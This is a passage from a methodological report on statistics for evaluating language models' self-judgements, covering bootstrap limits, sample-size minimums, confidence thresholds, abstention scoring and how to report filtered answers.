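Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such methods on simulated results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies normal approximations in large samples.) Intervals from Fisher's test contain the true odds ratio at least as often as their stated confidence level, but they tend to be too wide in small samples. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came closest to the stated level. For single percentages, such as accuracy among endorsed answers, they recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals, which stay between 0% and 100%.

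### What resampling cannot repair

Researchers often use the bootstrap instead of formulas. They draw many new samples from their data, with replacement, and measure how much the result varies. Lu sensibly draws whole questions, so that answers to the same question stay together, but the new samples can only contain answers that were in the original.

The bootstrap therefore can't fill an empty cell. OLMo has no film pairs with only the wrong answer endorsed, so every new sample has none either. Very small cells cause a related problem. In the MMLU test, OLMo rejected only four correct answers. About 2% of new samples would contain none of them, and roughly another 12% would contain only one of the four, possibly repeated. An AUC is undefined when there are none, and Lu calculates intervals only from samples that give a valid result. The bootstrap also can't show what a fifth such answer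 would have looked like.

Even in simpler cases, bootstrap intervals can be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples they contained the true accuracy less often than their nominal rate. Qiu simulated tests of 40 programming tasks and resampled whole software projects. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight projects, 53% with two and never with one. Widening simple intervals by the square root of the design effect, with the correlation estimated from earlier results, restored coverage to 94–95%. But this correction was not enough for a different score, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and Qiu did not test it on odds ratios.

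Lu's main intervals account for variation in the questions, but not in the sets of eight answers or in which correct and wrong answers were drawn from each set. A researcher could measure this variation by generating the answers and drawing from them again. More bootstrap samples wouldn't capture it, but they would make the ends of the intervals more stable. Lu used 1,000 bootstrap samples for the main results but only 100 for the threshold check, where the two or three most extreme samples determine each end of an interval.

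### Calculating a minimum

No single minimum suits every study. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a sample size above which normal approximations become safe, because that size depends on the context. But a researcher can choose a level of precision and calculate how many answers it requires.

Suppose the 95% interval should extend no further than a factor F either side of the odds ratio. The four counts must then satisfy

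1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D ≤ (ln F / 1.96)²

| Factor F | Interval around an odds ratio of 3 | Minimum in smallest cell, if the others are huge | Minimum in each cell, if all are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 to 6 | 8 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 2 to 4.5 | 24 | 94 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 to 3.75 | 78 | 309 |
| 1.1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 423 | 1,692 |

These figures assume independent answers. The formula is also least reliable for the first row, so a Bayesian or exact interval would be a useful check.

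A pilot study can turn these cell sizes into a total. If a, b, c and d are the shares of all judged answers that end up in each cell after filtering, the number of answers to judge is

N = (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) / (ln F / 1.96)²

For OLMo in mathematics with F = 1.25, N is about 1,400 without a filter and 10,200 at τ = 0.8. Only 29% of the questions gave OLMo both a correct and a wrong answer, and each of those supplied two answers to judge. With the filter, the study would therefore need about 17,900 questions, more than three times the 5,549 that Lu used.

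The accuracy of the result depends on how well the pilot estimates the smallest cell's share. If a pilot finds four answers there, the expected number in a pilot of that size could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10, and the required total would vary almost as widely. It is safer to plan with a share near the bottom of that range, or to run a larger pilot first.

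## How should a threshold be chosen and reported?

No single threshold suits every study. The direction of a result, such as whether endorsed answers are correct more often than rejected ones, can hold at every threshold, and researchers can check this by trying several. The size of an effect, such as an odds ratio, usually changes with the threshold and is hard to interpret without the keep rate and the unfiltered figure alongside it.

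### What Lu's four thresholds show

The next table gives the full results of Lu's threshold check, which compared the self-judgement and correctness directions in 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer. A positive difference means the self-judgement direction had the higher AUC.

| Threshold | Positive differences | 95% intervals above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 228 (81%) | 178 (64%) |
| 0.6 | 239 (85%) | 193 (69%) |
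| 0.7 | 252 (90%) | 196 (70%) |
| 0.8 | 251 (90%) | 205 (73%) |

The first row matters most because its threshold removes no answers. The other rows add less information than they seem to because their samples overlap. In Llama's mathematics sample, 3,440 of the 4,569 answers kept at a threshold of 0.7 are also kept at 0.8.

The number of intervals above zero rose while the samples shrank, which suggests the differences grew relative to their sampling error. But Lu gives the average AUC differences only for the main sample at 0.7, so readers can't tell from these counts how much the differences grew.

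The same thresholds are also a much stricter test for some models than for others. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 86% of OLMo's mathematics answers but only 4% of Qwen2.5-14B's film answers. A stable result for Qwen therefore doesn't show that the result would hold if half its answers were removed. Testing that would require thresholds much closer to 1.

### Why direction is safer than size

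If accuracy never falls as the rating rises, filtering can't reverse the direction of the relationship between verdicts and correctness. Endorsed answers at any rating are then at least as accurate as rejected answers at any rating, so the rejected group can't have the higher average accuracy, whichever ratings the filter keeps. The filter can still make the gap between the groups larger or smaller.

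If the condition fails, a filter can reverse the direction. For example, a model might give each of four ratings to equal numbers of answers, and be right on 60% of those it rates 0.9, 80% of those it rates 0.6, 50% of those it rates 0.4 and 70% of those it rates 0.1. Without a filter, 70% of endorsed answers and 60% of rejected ones are correct. A filter at 0.8 keeps only the answers rated 0.9 and 0.1, so the figures become 60% and 70%. This reversal does not occur in Lu's data, where the odds ratio is above 1 in all eight samples at all four thresholds.

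A ranking of models depends on the size of each model's result, not just its direction, so it can change with the threshold. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-14B has a higher odds ratio than Llama on film questions (4.0 against 3.5), but at τ = 0.8 it has a lower one (4.3 against 4.7), as calculated from Lu's counts. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a ranking based on only one threshold would still put one model first.

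### Choosing one threshold or several

Fixing the threshold τ before seeing the results stops researchers from picking the value that gives the most impressive figure. For OLMo on films, they could otherwise choose among odds ratios of 6.4, 8.9, 13.6 and 23.2. But a threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor one, and using the same threshold for several models assumes that a rating of 0.7 means about the same thing for each.

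If people will act on the judgements, the costs of errors can provide a reason for a particular value. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applies a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. Give each outcome a number of points. A model should answer only if its probability of being right is above

threshold = (points for abstaining − points for a wrong answer) / (points for a right answer − points for a wrong answer)

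If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0, the threshold is 0.8. The same reasoning leads to a symmetric filter if endorsing a wrong answer and rejecting a right one do equal harm. If one does more harm, endorsing and rejecting need different thresholds.

The rule also assumes that the ratings are calibrated. By Lu's counts, Llama rated 948 of its mathematics answers at 0.8 or more, and 654 of them were correct. With a penalty of 4 points per error, releasing them all would score 654 − (4 × 294) = −522, so it would be better to release none. When ratings are miscalibrated like this, the researcher should apply the rule to the accuracy observed at each rating instead of the rating itself.

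Different users have different costs, so Ravikumar recommends publishing results for a range of thresholds. The paper rescores published results for eight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with a penalty of 1 or 2 points for each wrong answer. Here are four of the eight:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Rank by correct answers | Rank, penalty of 1 | Rank, penalty of 2 |
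|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

These are old models, but the same thing can happen with any models that abstain at different rates. Each model's answers are the same in all three rankings. Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first under the larger penalty because it attempted only a quarter of the questions. A system that never answered would score zero, which is higher than all eight models' scores at either penalty.

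### Matching models on keep rate

A researcher can set a separate threshold for each model, chosen to keep the same share of each model's answers. Using one threshold for all models exaggerated the difference between OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B on films, but it can also hide a difference. In mathematics at τ = 0.8, Llama's odds ratio is 5.0 and Qwen2.5-7B's is 4.9, although the filter keeps far fewer of Llama's answers. Lowering Llama's threshold to 0.6 keeps about as many of its answers as the filter kept of Qwen's at 0.8, and Llama's odds ratio drops to 3.1 (calculated from Lu's counts).

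In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used matching to compare ways of getting models to withhold doubtful answers. The I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence rating, states the points for each outcome and adds principles such as telling the truth. The researchers tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. When simply allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 22.0% of those wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% and got 35.5% of those wrong.

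Those error rates don't show which prompt was better at picking answers to withhold, because the first prompt withheld far more. So the researchers also ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and released the top 56%, the same share as I-CALM. This gave an error rate of 32.3%, slightly lower than I-CALM's. I-CALM did better than the confidence ranking on the other two models, from Google and Meta.

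That experiment gave +1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. By Chow's rule, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 0.7, but just 64.5% of its answers were right (both numbers are calculated from the study's figures). A stated threshold therefore doesn't guarantee how a model will behave.

Matching on keep rate assumes that certainty ranks each model's answers sensibly, but not that 0.8 means the same in every model. The matched samples can still differ, as in the mathematics comparison above, where Qwen endorses 85% of its kept answers and Llama 34%. Taking the same share from each side of the scale would remove that difference.

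Ravikumar argues that calibration figures for different models are strictly comparable only when the models answer the same share of questions, since a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated. Lu's counts suggest that selecting confident judgements can also make calibration look worse, which is another reason to match the shares. Ravikumar also points out that a matched comparison measures how well models rank their own answers. It doesn't show whether anyone should rely on those answers, because that depends on how harmful an error would be.

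### Keeping the whole scale

Researchers who have all the ratings can avoid a threshold by estimating how accuracy changes along the rating scale. Llama's accuracy in mathematics, for example, rises steeply at low ratings and then levels off. A filter at 0.8 keeps only the two ends of the scale, so the remaining ratings don't show where most of the rise happens.

This approach needs either enough answers at every level or an assumption about the shape of the curve. A straight line fits Llama's ratings poorly, while a flexible curve is less precise where ratings are scarce.

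The AUC of the ratings can be reported without plotting a curve or choosing a threshold. For this reason, Gorbett and Jana (2026) chose AUC as their main measure in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, which tests whether one model's surprise at another's answer indicates an error. For Llama in mathematics, Lu's counts give an AUC between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on how the ratings are ordered within each band. This range is much narrower than the one for the answers left at τ = 0.8.

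Analyses that need labels can keep "uncertain" as a third label, as in the six-cell table for medical tests. Changing the threshold then moves answers between categories without removing any from the table. Researchers still have to choose the boundaries, but readers can see how many answers fall between them.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) makes a stronger case for a third category. It calls a statement true for a model if the model's knowledge supports the statement strongly enough, false if it supports the negation strongly enough, and "neither" if it supports neither strongly enough. The thresholds for true and false can differ.

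In one study, researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and words, including statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false. A symmetric filter that drops the middle band of such scores would therefore keep many statements that the model has no information about.

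The study is a limited guide to self-judgements because it probed statements the researchers had written, not models' verdicts on their own answers. An invented city also may not resemble a real gap in a model's knowledge.

The judgement probability raises a similar problem because it is calculated from "Yes" and "No" alone. It is 0.5 whether a model gives each word a probability of 0.45 or 0.02. In the first case the model is undecided between the two verdicts, but in the second it would probably have written something else. Reporting the sum of the two probabilities alongside the judgement probability would distinguish these cases.

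### What can we infer about discarded answers?

A reader who has only the filtered results can give some answers more weight to restore the original balance between endorsed and rejected answers, but this can't show how accurate the discarded answers were.

Reweighting corrects only part of the filter's effect on Llama's mathematics sample. The filter at τ = 0.8 lowers the share of correct answers from 50% to 41.4%. Weighting the remaining answers to restore the original share of endorsements raises the estimate to 45.6%. Most of the remaining error comes from the answers Llama rejected. Of the strongly rejected answers, which the filter kept, 31% were correct, compared with 55% of the weakly rejected answers it removed (calculated from Lu's counts).

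We can at least calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose we know how many endorsed answers the filter removed but not how many of those were correct. The lowest possible accuracy among all endorsed answers assumes that every missing one was wrong, and the highest assumes that every one was right:

lowest = correct endorsed answers kept / all endorsed answers

highest = (correct endorsed answers kept + endorsed answers removed) / all endorsed answers

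Llama endorsed 2,616 mathematics answers. The filter at 0.8 keeps 948 of them, 654 of which are correct, and removes 1,668. The lowest possible accuracy is therefore 654 / 2,616, or 25%, and the highest is 2,322 / 2,616, or 89%. The full data give 65%. These are the results for all eight samples, calculated from Lu's counts:

| Model and subject | Accuracy of endorsed answers kept at τ = 0.8 | Possible range for all endorsed answers | Actual accuracy of all endorsed answers |
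|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 59% | 54% to 62% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 68% | 59% to 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 82% | 71% to 85% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 77% | 66% to 80% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 75% | 46% to 84% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 69% | 25% to 89% | 65% |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 82% | 28% to 94% | 72% |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 61% | 5% to 97% | 56% |

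The width of each range equals the share of endorsed answers that the filter removed. More data wouldn't narrow the range if the filter kept removing the same share. For OLMo in mathematics, the filtered results alone rule out almost no possible values.

The calculation requires the number of discarded answers on each side. If we know only that the filter removed 3,348 of Llama's answers in total, the range widens to 15–93%, because all of them might have been endorsements.

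Extra information can narrow the range. Lu's design made exactly half of the answers correct, so 1,971 of the discarded answers must have been correct. Only 1,680 of the discarded answers were rejections, so at least 291 of the correct ones were endorsements. That raises the lower limit for Llama from 25% to 36%. If we instead assume that accuracy never falls as the rating rises, weak endorsements must be at least as accurate as strong rejections and no more accurate than strong endorsements, which gives a range of 45% to 69%.

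Grading some of the discarded answers would help more than relying on either assumption. Grading 100 of Llama's discarded endorsements, chosen at random, would give an estimate for all 2,616 endorsed answers with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

### Recording what the filter removed

When a model abstains, there may be no answer to grade. Zong and colleagues therefore asked for a best guess after every abstention, so they could calculate how many errors each method had withheld and how many correct answers it had let through.

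| Method, GPT-5 mini | Questions answered | Errors withheld | Correct answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 88% | 47% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 66% | 82% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 64% | 81% |

Simple permission to abstain caught the most errors, but it also withheld more than half of the answers that GPT-5 mini would have got right. Its low error rate of 22% doesn't reflect those lost correct answers. These figures are estimates, because the forced guess may differ from the answer the model would have given had it not abstained. Studies of self-judgement usually avoid this problem because the model answers before it judges.

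Ravikumar wants papers to report the abstention rate alongside accuracy, and compares two models that both have an accuracy of 0.85, one abstaining on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. If 0.85 is their accuracy on the questions they attempt, the first answers 81% of all questions correctly and the second 51%. For the same reason, a paper that reports calibration after discarding uncertain judgements should also report the share of judgements it kept.

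*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) is a good example of how to report exclusions. The study measured how evenly open models spread probability when asked for a random whole number. Some models rarely replied with a bare number, so before starting the analysis, Ansari set two minimums for the probability of a valid reply. The lower one removed 1,247 of 12,325 results, which the paper describes in groups. The higher one, 10%, removed three more cases from the main comparison, and the paper gives the results for each.

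One of the three excluded models would have ranked first. The base version of Mistral-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, had the most even spread, with a distance of 0.061 from a perfectly even one. OLMo-2-7B leads the published ranking with 0.063. But Mistral gave valid replies a total probability of only 2.7%, compared with 99.5% for OLMo. Ansari reports these figures, so readers who disagree with the 10% rule can put Mistral back in first place.

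A cut-off can also magnify a tiny difference between computers. In the study, one model's most likely number had a probability of 0.579 on one computer and 0.581 on another. After a common sampling rule removed the least likely options, 5 numbers remained on the first computer and 11 on the second. A rating close to τ could likewise pass on one computer and fail on another, so the description of the filter should include the software and number format.

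Lu publishes histograms of the ratings, counts at every threshold and the four cells for each model, which is enough to calculate all the ranges above. A study that filters self-judgements should report at least:

- a histogram of all the ratings for each model, with missing readings separate from real ratings of 0.5
- the exact rule, including what happens to ratings equal to the threshold, whether the researcher fixed it in advance, and whether it applies to single answers or pairs
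- the number of endorsed and rejected answers before and after filtering
- the four cells for each model and subject at every threshold used
- the main results without a filter
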